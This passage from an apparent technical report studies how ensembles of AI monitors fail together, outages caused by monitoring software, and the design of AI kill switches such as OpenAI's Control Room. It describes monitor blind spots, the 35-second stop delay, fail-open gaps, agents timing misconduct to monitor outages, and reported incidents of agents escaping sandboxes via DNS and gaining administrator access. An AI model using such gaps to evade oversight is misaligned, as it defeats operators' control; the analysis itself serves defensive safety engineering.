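| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| The six frontier and five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three models in the second row come from three different companies, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their panel had the lowest effective number in the table but was still the most accurate. On a second set of 300 safety-related pairs, the mixed panel scored highest, at 71.3% compared with 68.0% for the three frontier models.

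The effective number is therefore a poor target on its own, because a designer can raise it by adding weak monitors whose errors are unrelated to those of the other monitors. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) cites a 2003 finding by Kuncheva and Whitaker that measures of diversity had only a weak and inconsistent link to the accuracy of combined systems. Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, found that a monitor's skill can matter more than the model family it comes from.

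Mistakes in the answer key can account for part of the correlation among accurate judges. Suppose 3% of the reference answers are wrong, and each judge independently makes true errors on 5% of the items. The judges will all appear to fail on most of the mislabelled items, which alone produces a measured correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that random labelling errors barely changed the correlation in a panel of ten weaker judges. Their result is less reassuring for the frontier models, because the weaker judges made so many errors of their own that a few bad labels mattered less.

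An average correlation also leaves out how the errors combine. Suppose three monitors each examine the same 100 cases, and compare two ways in which their errors could fall:

| | Arrangement A | Arrangement B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases each monitor gets wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Cases each pair gets wrong together | 1 | 1 |
| Cases all three get wrong | 1 | 0 |
| Cases a majority gets wrong | 1 | 3 |

In both arrangements, every pair of monitors has a correlation of zero, so the effective number of monitors is three. But a system that stops on any one alarm misses one danger in arrangement A and none in B, while one that requires a majority misses one in A and three in B.

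*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often three or more models all fail together. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), about 2.5 times as many as a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations. With only 17 such problems, the true ratio could plausibly lie between 1.7 and 3.4. No method that picks one of the models' answers, by vote or otherwise, could score above 94.8% on the 330 problems.

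Errors can also cluster in part of a panel. Hossain and colleagues built a test in which the errors fell mainly on a group of judges that shared a bias. The measured correlation dropped from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number of judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the majority's verdicts had become less reliable. Operators who measure only the average correlation could mistake this for an improvement.

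### Why monitors cannot detect an error they all share

Operators often treat disagreement between monitors as a warning that something is wrong. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why this warning fails for shared errors. In a simple version of their model, each judge's score is

score = true value + shared error + the judge's own error

Suppose three monitors rate how suspicious an action is, from 0 to 10. The action deserves an 8, but the monitors share a blind spot that lowers every score by 6. With individual errors of +0.5, 0 and −0.5, they report 2.5, 2 and 1.5. A harmless action that deserves a 2 would produce the same scores if the monitors had the same individual errors and no shared error, so an overseer can't distinguish the two actions from the scores alone.

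The difference between two scores depends only on the monitors' own errors, because the shared error cancels. The average keeps it. If the shared error has variance C and each monitor's own error has variance U, the error of the average has variance

C + U/n

The expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the scores around their average, is U(n − 1)/n, which does not depend on C. Adding monitors shrinks U/n but leaves C unchanged.

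Shared errors matter more when a process selects for them, even unintentionally. If a training program generates many responses and keeps the one that the judges rate highest, it will tend to keep responses that they overrate. Under Afrin and Shihab's assumptions, the upper limit on this overrating grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of responses, so going from 10 responses to 1,000 raises the limit by a factor of about 1.7. Adding judges reduces only the part of the limit that comes from their separate errors.

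Detecting a shared error therefore requires a reference outside the panel or a justified assumption about the errors. For AI monitors, the reference could be a set of transcripts in which people have established what happened, including planted examples of misconduct. A single stronger AI judge is not enough, because if it scores an action one point too high, all the monitors will appear to share an error of scoring it one point too low. Afrin and Shihab recommend using two references that work in different ways, such as an exact automatic check and a separate AI judge.

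Hossain and colleagues propose using a small set of trusted examples, and their methods needed about 100. Kohli's estimate of the effective number stabilized after about 200. Sets of this size can reveal a common blind spot but can't rule out a rare one. If no shared miss occurs in 100 examples of misconduct, the true rate could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence.

### When a family and a source fail together

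Monitors can also fail together because they read the same false information, in which case better or more diverse models may not help. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) separated the two causes by varying both the model and the information it received.

In the experiment, an AI agent proposes to pay a supplier, and monitors check the payment before it goes through. The supplier's invoice, the buyer's own record of the supplier, and the supplier's web portal all give the correct account and amount. Each monitor sees only one of these sources. In the terms used for shutdown systems, approving a fraudulent payment corresponds to a failure on demand, and blocking a correct payment corresponds to a spurious trip.

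Zanolini begins with a theoretical case of nine monitors, in which three model families each read three sources. Suppose every monitor from family A fails, and so does every monitor that reads the invoice:

| | Invoice | Buyer's record | Supplier's portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Family B | wrong | right | right |
| Family C | wrong | right | right |

Three monitors fail because of the family and three because of the source. One monitor is in both groups, so five of the nine are wrong. If the payment is fraudulent, a majority approves it.

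Changing the number of votes required does not solve the problem. To block the fraud, the threshold must be at least six approvals. But if the payment is correct and the same five monitors wrongly reject it, only four approvals remain, so the threshold can be no higher than four. Zanolini proves that giving the monitors different weights doesn't help either.

A rule that considers which monitors approved can handle both cases. It approves a payment unless one family and one source together cover all the approvals, meaning that every approving monitor belongs to that family or uses that source. The five wrong monitors fit this description, so the rule blocks the fraudulent payment. The other four come from two families and two sources, and no combination of one family and one source covers all four, so the rule approves the correct payment.

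A majority vote can be sufficient again in a larger grid. With four families and four sources, the same kind of failure affects 7 of 16 monitors, so the other nine can still outvote them.

### Counting sources instead of votes

Zanolini then tested 12 real monitors, made from four small open models reading three sources each. The models came from Meta, Mistral AI, Alibaba and Google. The tests included attempts to make monitors approve frauds or reject correct payments. Zanolini pre-registered the main tests, fixing the hypotheses and success criteria before running them.

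In a pilot study, whenever monitors reliably approved a fraud together, they all read the same source, whatever their family. Those that wrongly rejected correct payments formed groups of 8 to 10, spread across all three sources. Some models were also much easier to mislead than others. Overall, the failures did not follow the pattern of the grid.

A second study with 6,560 new cases confirmed the pattern for frauds. Reading the same source strongly predicted that two monitors would approve the same frauds (rank correlation 0.77). Belonging to the same family did not make joint approval more likely (rank correlation −0.21). Knight and Leveson's programmers all worked from one specification, so their experiment could not separate the effects of shared information from those of shared habits.

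This led to a rule that approves a payment only if the monitors approving it have read at least two different sources. If the invoice is false, the four monitors that read it may all approve a fraudulent payment, but they count as one source, so the rule blocks it. A correct payment still goes through when nine monitors wrongly reject it, as long as the other three have not all read the same source.

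A vote count can't both withstand one false source and allow the correct payment. Withstanding one false source requires at least five approvals, but only three monitors approve the correct payment. The table compares the rules on attacks that Zanolini had not used to tune them.

| Rule | Frauds approved | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 must approve | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Majority (7 of 12) | 0.0% | 57.1% |
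| Best simple count (5 of 12) | 0.1% | 33.2% |
| Best weighted vote | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| At least two sources | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Counting sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counts votes blocked 7.4% and approved the same share of frauds. The tests were full of attempts to cause errors, so false rejections should be rarer in ordinary use. In four tests, Zanolini tuned the rules without one family's attacks and then tested them on those attacks. The advantage of counting sources ranged from 3.6 to 5.3 percentage points, and in three of the four tests it was below the 5 points that Zanolini had set in advance as a meaningful gain.

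Under the two-source rule, a fraud that fools the readers of one source needs only one mistaken approval from a reader of another source to go through, which explains the 0.1%. Requiring two approvals, rather than one, from outside any single source removed these cases but blocked 13.2% of correct payments.

Zanolini also ran larger models on a sample of the pilot's cases, but did not pre-register this part. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict in all 1,020 comparisons, and each approved a fraud only when the source it read was false. On these cases, using three models from different companies to read the same source added no protection over a single model, while having one model read three sources separately provided useful redundancy. With Opus and Astra, every rule that required approvals from two sources, but not all three, made no errors. Requiring all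 monitors to approve blocked 31% of correct payments, because one false source was enough to block a payment.

### The worst case and a simple rule engine

The 12 monitors also failed a stricter test that Zanolini had pre-registered. The test required a rule that could approve every correct payment and refuse every fraud, given all the groups of monitors that had failed together. One group contained 10 of the 12 monitors, which rejected correct payments at least half of the time, and the other two monitors both read the invoice.

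Two situations then look identical to the voter:

- The payment is correct. Ten monitors wrongly reject it, and the two invoice readers rightly approve it.
- The payment is fraudulent and the invoice is false. The two invoice readers wrongly approve it, and the other ten rightly reject it.

The voter must approve the first payment and refuse the second, but no rule can do this because the voter receives the same 12 verdicts in both cases. The impossibility proof for three Byzantine generals has the same form. Zanolini had decided in advance that this outcome would count as a negative result, and reports it as one.

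Adding a simple thirteenth monitor restored the condition, which then held in every statistical resampling of the data. The monitor was a rule engine, an ordinary program that compares the payment's fields with the buyer's record of the supplier. It approves correct payments, so their approvals now come from two sources, and it rejects fraudulent payments when only the invoice is false. With this monitor added, the two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote count.

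The rule engine has much the same role as the simple channel in Littlewood and Rushby's argument. It could easily be outvoted in a plain vote of 13, but under the two-source rule its approval can be the one that lets a correct payment through. It still depends on the record it reads, so if that record is false and every AI monitor fails at the same time, no correct judgment remains. The system would need three rule engines reading three independent records to guarantee a correct decision when one record is false and all the AI monitors are misled. Zanolini accepts that such a system would not need AI monitors for this task.

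### From benchmarks to AI agents

The formula for the effective number applies to any set of monitors, but the correlations in these experiments do not carry over directly to other models and tasks. They range from about 0.2 to 0.6 depending on both. Most come from short questions with one accepted answer, and Kohli warns that correlations may differ for tasks such as code review. An agent's transcript can cover hours of work, and the evidence of misconduct may lie in the combination of several steps.

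Operators also need separate figures for missed dangers and false alarms, because Zanolini found that different groups of monitors made each kind of error. Suppose 10 of 10,000 transcripts contain misconduct. A correlation between the monitors' errors across all 10,000 would mostly reflect false alarms, even if every monitor had missed the same 10 cases. To measure shared misses, operators have to test the monitors on known misconduct, planted or real.

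The result about sources is probably the most useful for monitoring agents. In most of the designs that Zanolini reviewed, each monitor sees the agent's whole record of actions. Five models that read the same transcript therefore cast five votes based on one source. A network log or a storage system's record of changed files could provide a second source, if the agent can't alter it. Two records that depend on the same upstream data count as one source.

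Zanolini expects the findings to hold for similar checks, such as refunds, purchases and requests for access, where independent records show what should happen. The case is weaker for judgement calls and for actions with only one source of truth. Zanolini suggests testing a different kind of check next, such as comparing code changes against tests and a specification.

The two-source rule also assumes that any one true source is enough to expose the problem, which holds for fraud in the payment task but often not in agent oversight. Suppose an agent hides a flaw in the code it writes, and three monitors separately read the code, the network log and the power meter. The sabotage does not affect network activity or power use, so two sources support letting the agent continue even if the code monitor has found the flaw. When only one source can reveal a danger, its monitor must be able to stop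 the agent on its own, which means that its false alarms will also stop the agent.

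## Outages caused by monitoring and protection software

The AI monitors in those experiments could do harm only by giving a wrong verdict. In a working data centre, a monitor also uses memory, processor time and network capacity, and if it crashes, it sometimes stops the work it is monitoring. Between July 2024 and March 2026, software meant to observe or protect a system caused or worsened six large outages. Reactor designers limit this kind of harm with relays and optical isolators. Software needs its own barriers, and after each outage the operator found that at least one was missing.

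### The CrowdStrike crash of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security sensor that monitors computers for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can observe every process and block malicious ones. An error in the kernel can crash the whole machine, while an error in an ordinary program usually crashes only that program.

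On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total.

The update contained detection rules rather than program code. An interpreter inside the sensor reads such rules and compares data about each event with the patterns they contain, so CrowdStrike can respond to a new kind of attack without changing the sensor itself. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reconstructs how one rule crashed the machines:

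1. In February 2024 a new version of the sensor added a type of rule for attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The definition of this type listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.
2. The test rules, and the first rules that CrowdStrike released, had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard accepts any value, so the missing input caused no trouble.
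3. On 19 July a new rule contained a specific pattern for the 21st input. CrowdStrike's validation program approved the rule because it relied on the definition, which listed 21 inputs.
4. The next time Windows reported an event of this kind, the interpreter tried to read a 21st value. It read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

Falcon's driver loads early during startup so it can catch malware that launches before ordinary programs. This made recovery harder, because affected machines could crash again each time they restarted.

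Several checks missed the fault. CrowdStrike had run 12 automated test cases and a stress test, and several earlier rules of the same type had worked on customers' machines. Microsoft's certification process tests each new version of the sensor, but only with the rule files that exist at the time. None of these checks combined a specific 21st pattern with the sensor's real list of 20 inputs, so all of them together protected against this fault no better than one would have.

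The interpreter had no bounds check, which compares a requested position with the length of the list before reading. CrowdStrike also sent the rule out without first updating a small group of machines, a safeguard called a staged release.

CrowdStrike added the bounds check on 25 July and corrected the number of inputs. It now tests every field with a specific pattern and runs more tests on each new rule before release. It sends new rules to a small group first and then to increasingly larger ones, with time in between to look for problems. Customers can choose when and where to install them. By 29 July, ten days after the crash, about 99% of the Windows sensors were online again.

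### How far security sensors have left the kernel

A sensor that runs outside the kernel can crash without bringing down Windows. Microsoft met security companies in September 2024 to discuss this, and later required companies in its antivirus partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor them. In June 2025, SecurityWeek reported that some partners would receive a private preview in July of a new platform for running sensors outside the kernel.

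Microsoft announced in *What's next* on 17 November 2026 that this platform was generally available on Windows 11. Windows now observes and blocks events at a low level, while the security product runs as an ordinary program and decides what to block. The first release covers files, processes, the registry (where Windows stores its settings) and the Object Manager, which handles other system resources. Windows can also recover if a security product or one of its rules causes trouble during start-up.

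Most products have yet to move out of the kernel. Of the eight companies on Microsoft's list, only Bitdefender and Sophos plan to support the platform in a product by the end of 2026. CrowdStrike plans to follow in the first quarter of 2027, when Microsoft's own Defender will have a preview version. CrowdStrike describes the platform as a way to "augment" Falcon's kernel-level protection, so part of Falcon will probably stay in the kernel. This also matters for AI oversight because CrowdStrike now sells a kill switch for AI agents that builds on the Falcon sensor.

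*Microsoft cambia Windows 11*, an Italian report from IlSoftware.it, notes that Microsoft has not banned kernel drivers, and that a sensor outside the kernel can still hang, slow the computer or apply the wrong rules. Detection will also depend more on one central Windows component. Two security products from different companies could then miss the same attack because Windows failed to report it to either.

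### The OpenAI outage of December 2024

OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of clusters of machines, managed with a system called Kubernetes. In each cluster, a control plane administers the machines and a data plane does the work, such as running models. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI installed a new telemetry service to collect measurements from the control planes, as part of an effort to make its systems more reliable.

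According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, a configuration error in a monitoring service made every machine send resource-intensive requests to its cluster's control plane, and the work needed for each request grew with the size of the cluster. If that work is proportional to the number of machines, the total load grows with the square of that number, so a cluster ten times as large puts 100 times the load on its control plane. OpenAI had tried the service on a test cluster the day before and found no problem.

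The data plane can mostly run without the control plane. But OpenAI's services found one another through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses, and DNS depended on the control plane. Each machine kept temporary copies of the addresses, which expired over about 20 minutes. These copies kept the services working while the change spread to every cluster between 2:51 and 3:20 p.m., and customers saw the first minor effects only at 3:16.

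OpenAI's engineers identified the cause at 3:16, but the first cluster did not recover until 4:36 and the last until 7:38. They needed the control plane to remove the telemetry service, but the service had overloaded it. They simultaneously shrank the clusters, blocked access to the control plane's administrative interface, and added servers to handle the requests, which eventually freed enough capacity to remove the service. Some clusters then stayed degraded because many services tried to download what they needed at the same time.

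Before the release, the engineers measured how much processor time and memory the telemetry service would use, but not the load it would put on the control plane. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* notes that overload is hard to catch in tests because all the software can work correctly until the system is under full load. Even a trial with some real traffic can miss it.

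OpenAI decided to monitor both the clusters and the services that run on them during every infrastructure rollout. It also planned emergency access to the control plane and a data plane that could keep running longer without it. To test these defences, OpenAI planned to release bad changes deliberately and check that its systems would detect and reverse them.

### Four more outages

Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 began in Service Control, which checks permissions, policies and quotas for each incoming request. According to Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata republished as *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), Google had released new checking code region by region from 29 May. The faulty part did not run in any region during the rollout because nobody had yet made the kind of policy change that triggered it. On 12 June someone added a policy with blank fields. Google's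 database copied it worldwide within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region because the new code could not handle the blanks.

Google had built a switch to turn off the new code, and engineers finished applying it within 40 minutes. But in the largest regions, so many Service Control tasks restarted at once that they overloaded the database they read from. One region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. Google promised to spread such data gradually, to keep new code switched off by default, and to let requests through if a check fails.

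On 19 October 2025, a database failure started an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) that health checks then made worse. These checks test the servers that a load balancer distributes traffic among, and remove any that seem unhealthy. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* describes how the system put new servers into service before their network settings had arrived. Checks on healthy equipment then alternately failed and passed, so the system kept removing working capacity and restoring it. This extra activity slowed the checks, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that removed more capacity.

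These were what reactor protection engineers call spurious trips. AWS detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. on 20 October, and at 9:36 its engineers switched off the automatic failover, which returned the healthy equipment to service. The company is adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had its worst outage since 2019 on 18 November 2025. Its bot-detection model distinguishes automated visitors from people using traits listed in a file. Cloudflare (2025) reports that a change to database permissions filled this file with duplicate entries. The proxies, the machines that pass traffic to the websites, normally used about 60 traits and allowed at most 200. The new file exceeded that limit, which caused an error that the code did not handle, and the proxies failed.

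The system generated a new file every five minutes and sent it across the whole network. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so good and bad files alternated and the network repeatedly recovered and failed. The engineers suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's separately hosted status page also went down by coincidence. The first errors appeared at about 11:20 UTC, but the engineers did not restore an old file worldwide until 14:30. Cloudflare decided to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks data from users, and to add more switches to turn features off across the network.

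On 4 March 2026, the release of a software circuit breaker caused an outage at OpenAI. A circuit breaker pauses an operation to prevent further harm, and OpenAI reports that this one had paused some of the changes that assign computing capacity to models. Other automated systems kept queuing changes based on increasingly outdated information. When the pause ended, the queued changes all ran at once and took many inference engines out of service. Engineers reassigned the capacity by hand, and service returned to normal after about 30 minutes. OpenAI said it would prevent queued actions from running in large batches after a long pause.

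### Shared mechanisms and their remedies

Four mechanisms recur in the operators' accounts, and each has a matching remedy.

| Mechanism | Outages | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A change takes effect everywhere at nearly the same time | CrowdStrike, Google, Cloudflare, both OpenAI outages | Staged release |
| A program trusts input from its own company | CrowdStrike, Google, Cloudflare | Bounds checks and a safe response to bad input |
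| A monitor overloads the system it serves or removes its capacity | OpenAI (2024), AWS, Cloudflare | Resource limits |
| Recovery tools depend on the part that failed | OpenAI (2024), AWS, Google, Cloudflare | A separate access path |

A staged release has to cover data as well as code. Google released its code in stages over two weeks without finding the fault, because the data that triggered it was sent out only afterwards, and went everywhere in seconds. CrowdStrike likewise tested its sensor thoroughly but treated new rules as mere configuration.

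The wait between stages also has to be longer than the time a fault takes to appear. Suppose a company updates its clusters in ten equal steps, three minutes apart, and a fault causes visible errors only after 20 minutes. By then seven steps are complete, and 70% of the clusters have the fault. With half an hour between steps, the errors would appear while only 10% had it. Surfing Complexity adds that a small first stage produces a small error signal, which is easier to overlook.

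Slower releases of protection software leave the last machines to be updated exposed for longer. Cloudflare refreshes its bot-detection file every few minutes because attackers keep changing their methods. One reasonable compromise is to put every update through a few automatic tests and a short first stage, and to skip later stages only for urgent threats.

Bounds checks take less work, but they help only if the program can do something safe when a check fails. Cloudflare's proxy did check the number of traits, but it crashed when the file listed too many. It could have rejected the file and kept using the previous one, which is roughly what the engineers later did by hand.

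A program that handles missing input can still fail when the input is wrong. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-checking system whenever that system did not respond successfully. During the October outage, the system returned invalid answers, so the site did not bypass it and locked out legitimate customers.

Resource limits on a monitor have to cover everything it can use up, including other systems' capacity. Cloudflare's debugging tools added detail to every error, and during the outage they processed so many errors that they consumed much of the processors' time and slowed the remaining traffic. OpenAI's telemetry service used modest resources on each machine but exhausted the control plane.

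Software that can remove equipment from service also needs a limit on how much it can remove. Suppose ten servers each run at 60% of capacity, and a faulty health check removes five of them. The remaining five would have to run at 120%, so some requests would fail even though all ten servers work. If the check can remove at most two, the other eight run at 75%. But when five servers really have failed, the limit leaves three of them in service until someone intervenes.

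Recovery can cause a second overload. Google's tasks all restarted together, and a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed Cloudflare's dashboard after engineers restored the correct file. Google's remedy is to make each task wait a random time before retrying, and longer after each failure. Queued actions can also become wrong while they wait, as happened with OpenAI's circuit breaker. An AI shutdown system that pauses thousands of jobs should therefore release them gradually, after checking what each one is about to do.

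A separate access path lets engineers reach a system when its normal controls are down. Engineers at AWS, like those at OpenAI, had to repair internal tools before they could continue the recovery. Google posted its first public notice about an hour late because the outage had disabled its status page, and some customers received no warning because their own monitors ran on Google Cloud. Cloudflare customers who weren't already logged in could not reach the dashboard because the login page used another Cloudflare service that had failed. Surfing Complexity describes a similar problem at Facebook in 2021, when the loss of the network and DNS cut engineers off from the data centres and broke their diagnostic tools.

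An emergency access path is hard to keep both available and secure. If it uses the same login service or DNS as everything else, it will fail when they do. If it bypasses the usual controls, an intruder or a misbehaving AI agent could use it too. It therefore needs its own authentication. It also needs regular tests, because staff may otherwise not discover that it's broken until they need it.

### Redundant systems with the same input

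All these companies had many copies of the equipment that failed. Google ran a separate copy of Service Control in each region, with its own database, but every database received the same blank fields. Copies in different places protect against a local fire or power cut, but they protect against a bad update only if someone notices it before it reaches them all.

Cloudflare happened to have some diversity because it was moving customers from an old version of its proxy to a new one. Both versions mishandled the same file, but in different ways. The new version returned errors. The old one kept passing traffic but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so customers' rules blocked many real people as bots. Customers on the old version who did not use bot scores were unaffected.

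Redundancy helped cause the original fault at AWS. Three independent programs in different locations could each update the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services rely. Each program checked only once, before it began, that its list of addresses was newer than the current one. One program ran so slowly that its check was out of date by the time it acted, and it replaced a new list with an old one. A second program, which was clearing out old lists, then deleted the one now in use and left DynamoDB without any addresses. A single program could not have had this conflict, but its failure would have stopped all updates.

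In a London outage on 20 October 2026, by contrast, the protection failed to act. Google Cloud (2026) reports that a data centre had two power feeds and a bank of emergency generators, which two redundant controllers could start. Staff had opened the breaker on feed B for repairs when a cable fault cut feed A. Both controllers ran the same logic and read the same voltage sensors, which were on the supply side of the open breaker. The sensors correctly showed that feed B had power, but none of it could reach the building. Neither controller started the generators, and the batteries ran out within minutes.

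The same reading also blocked the staff's attempt to switch the load remotely. They moved the site to a standby supply by hand, but customers had problems for about six hours. A third controller with the same logic would not have helped. Google changed the logic to check the breaker's position as well as the voltage.

### What published reports leave out

Operators mostly publish detailed reports about large failures. AWS commits to a public report when an issue has "broad and significant customer impact", for example when a large share of a service's infrastructure fails. A monitor that crashes a few servers for a minute doesn't meet that standard, nor does a bad update that a staged release stops on the first few machines. The six outages therefore can't show how often monitoring software harms its host or how often the remedies succeed.

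Surfing Complexity cites the 2024 OpenAI outage as support for a wider conjecture about the role of reliability tools in failures of reliable systems. The conjecture is plausible because such tools often reach every machine and have unusual powers. Testing it would require counting all outages, including small ones, and how many of them began in ordinary software.

The operators also write these reports themselves, in varying detail. CrowdStrike published an analysis of the crashed computer's memory, and Cloudflare published the database query that produced the duplicates. OpenAI's much shorter report on the March 2026 outage does not give the share of requests that failed or explain why the circuit breaker had paused the changes.

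## AI shutdown systems in use and proposed

OpenAI announced Control Room on 9 November 2026, after its agents got past the barriers between them and the internet in July and September. *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every research job in which a model produces output, whether for training, evaluation or data processing. Permission from Control Room works like the current in a reactor's trip relay, in that a job can obtain model output only while the permission lasts.

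### How Control Room stops a job

ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) lists the steps:

1. A researcher starts a job. The job's code registers with Control Room, which links it to an approved safety case (a documented argument that the work is acceptably safe) and returns an identifier.
2. The job attaches this identifier to each request for model output and sends the request to an inference engine.
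3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. If it does, the model generates a response.
4. A person or a monitoring system orders a stop, and Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
5. At the next check, Control Room denies permission and the engine refuses the request.

A job can use several models on different engines, and an engine can serve several jobs, so shutting down an engine would interrupt unrelated work and might leave the dangerous job running elsewhere. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* explains that stopping a job's identifier cuts the job off from every engine and model.

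OpenAI put the check in the few inference programs that all research output passes through. OpenAI releases these programs centrally, so the check still works when an experiment's code is broken. If the check had been in the researchers' constantly changing code, every experiment would have had to install it correctly. The drawback is that one faulty update could cause the same failure in every program that receives it, for example by making the programs treat an error message as permission.

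Someone could also start an engine without the check, by accident or on purpose. OpenAI uses both ordinary programs and AI agents to search continuously for such engines.

Because traffic is so high, a caching layer stores Control Room's permissions so that engines can reuse them instead of checking every request. If an engine obtains permission just before someone stops the job, the stored copy can keep the job going until the copy expires. For example, if a job sends an engine 100 requests a second and the engine can reuse a permission for 30 seconds, the engine contacts Control Room once in that time instead of 3,000 times. Halving the storage time would halve the longest delay in stopping a job but double the number of checks.

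OpenAI puts the maximum delay at 35 seconds, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* quotes the company as saying it is working to reduce the delay to zero. Control Room could reduce it by notifying the engines as soon as it marks a job as stopped, with expiry as a fallback if a notice gets lost. A model that writes 100 tokens (word fragments) a second can produce 3,500 in 35 seconds, enough for many short commands.

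Deciding to stop can take far longer. In September 2026 an agent in training exploited weak filtering of DNS queries, which look up network addresses, to consult an outside chatbot. Diario TI reports that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. Someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later. The 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives an order, so shortening them would have made little difference unless staff had also decided sooner. OpenAI said at the time that it was correcting these operational gaps.

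A stopped job may also be able to keep acting, because its code still runs. For example, a script that the agent has already started can go on copying files. An agent that can reach an outside chatbot may even have a source of model output that does not pass through OpenAI's engines.

### Where the published design has redundancy

| Part | In Control Room | Redundancy described | Left open in the published accounts |
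|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | An AI model that reviews the job's activity | Several stages of review; a person can also order a stop | Whether a job stops if its monitor fails |
| Voter | None; one order is enough | A person and a monitoring system can each give the order | How the service resolves conflicting orders |
| Authorisation service | The central Control Room service | OpenAI built it to keep working when other systems fail | How many copies exist, and whether they share software |
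| Stopping device | The engine's refusal | Searches for engines without the check | Whether a second device acts if an engine does not refuse |

A person and a monitoring system that can each order a stop resemble a 1oo2 arrangement, but the person usually learns of the danger from the monitor, as happened in September. If the monitor misses it, the person probably will too, so the two together provide little more protection than one channel. The same dependence limited the value of reactor operators in the Westinghouse study.

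Several copies of Control Room would keep jobs running if one copy crashed, but if they all used the same software, they would all grant the same mistaken permission. The engines' fail-closed rule wouldn't help, since it applies only when an answer is missing.

### Fail-closed or fail-open

OpenAI's Control Room has a fail-closed rule that blocks all model output while the service is down, including when an attacker has disabled the service. When OpenAI announced the system, the rule already applied to research with frontier models, and the company planned to extend it to its other research within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

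The rule covers the loss of Control Room itself, but if a transcript reader hangs, Control Room receives no stop order and nothing prompts it to withdraw permission. A designer could make permission depend on recent proof that the monitor is still reading the job. Diario TI's detailed account mentions no such condition, so the chain may fail closed at the service but fail open at the monitor.

If a monitoring service is down 0.1% of the time, or almost nine hours a year, a fail-closed design stops work during those hours, while a fail-open design lets it continue unmonitored. If misconduct happens at random times, only 0.1% of it would fall within the outages, far less than working monitors are likely to miss. On that assumption, failing closed seems to prevent too little misconduct to justify the lost work.

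The assumption fails if an agent can detect or cause an outage, because it can then wait to misbehave until nobody is watching. With a fail-closed design, crashing the monitor would only stop the agent's own work. Diario TI reports that the agents in the July incident later obtained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, so an attack on the monitoring itself is a realistic concern there.

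Failing closed is also easier to accept when stopping is safe. A research job can usually resume from a saved state, but a model that helps run a hospital or a power grid may have no safe state to stop in, like an aircraft in cruise. After its June 2025 outage, Google chose to make its cloud's permission checks fail open.

Control Room does not cover the systems through which OpenAI serves its customers. OpenAI told the press that these systems are already more centralised and that it can withdraw a model from them quickly, but Diario TI notes that the company did not say how long this would take.

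False stops make a fail-closed design harder to keep. Suppose 10,000 jobs run each day and a monitor wrongly stops one in 1,000 of them, or ten a day. If a real emergency occurs once a month, staff see about 300 false stops for each real one. They will reasonably expect the next stop to be false too, and researchers who have lost work will ask for exemptions. Ye warned that frequent false stops have the same effect in process plants. An exempted job then has no working monitor.

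Precautions have already slowed OpenAI's research. The company writes that its stricter security standards have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also paused training of its most capable models twice in three months, according to The Insider, and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

A stop can also be partial. Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters only for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then examined the remaining workloads one at a time. Similarly, when a monitor fails, the job could lose its network access and tools immediately, and lose its model output only if the fault lasts.

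Pausing a session also disrupts work less than terminating it. An OpenAI monitor for long-running sessions pauses the session and alerts the user, who may resume the work if the alarm was false. This reduces the pressure to remove the monitor. However, it leaves the decision to a user who wants the task finished and who, after many false alarms, may resume without checking the alert.

### Coverage as a sensor fault

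A monitor cannot detect problems in a job transcript it never receives. Voting among monitors that share an incomplete feed cannot correct this, because they all miss the same transcripts.

Let c be the share of activity that the monitors cover and d the share of misconduct they detect within it. If misconduct is equally common in the activity they don't cover, they detect c × d of all misconduct. With c = 90% and d = 50%, that is 45%. Better monitors could raise d to 99% and the total to 89%, but adding monitors can't raise the total above 90% unless they cover more activity. If agents behave worse where they aren't monitored, the total is lower.

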